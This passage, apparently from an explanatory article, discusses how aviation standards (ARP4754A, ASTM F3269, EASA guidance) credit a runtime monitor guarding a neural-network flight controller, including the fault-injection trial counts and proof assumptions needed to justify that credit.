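Civil aviation has a similar rule, but it sets a minimum for the network's rigour. SAE's ARP4754A, a guide to developing aircraft systems, grades development rigour from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, a developer can build one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A monitored network could therefore drop from level A to no lower than level C, which is stricter than ASTM F3269, under which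 the network may remain unproven. The reduction also requires the monitor and the network to be independent, which they are not if they share a faulty airspeed sensor or an incorrect aircraft model.

EASA's general principle is that assurance should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. In its example, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses on the ground may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies the tool's output. A flight monitor can rarely provide this level of verification. It can check that a command keeps the aircraft inside the safe set, but not that the command is the right one for the task.

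The monitor can't receive more credit than its tests support. Suppose again that the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. To limit catastrophes to one in a billion hours, the monitor and the backup controller together can fail to save the aircraft only once in 100,000 network failures. Showing this by injecting faults would take about 300,000 independent trials without a loss. The 299 trials described earlier support a detection rate of 99 per cent. With a backup controller that recovers the aircraft 98 per cent of the time, about one network failure in 34 would still end in an accident, far more than the one in 100,000 allowed.

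A proof that the switching rule keeps the aircraft safe can support more credit than trials can, because it covers anything the network commands, provided that its assumptions hold. The developer then has to show how often those assumptions fail, and service records are the best evidence for that. Records from calm airports would be weak evidence about crosswinds on the new route, so the credit should apply only to the conditions the records cover.
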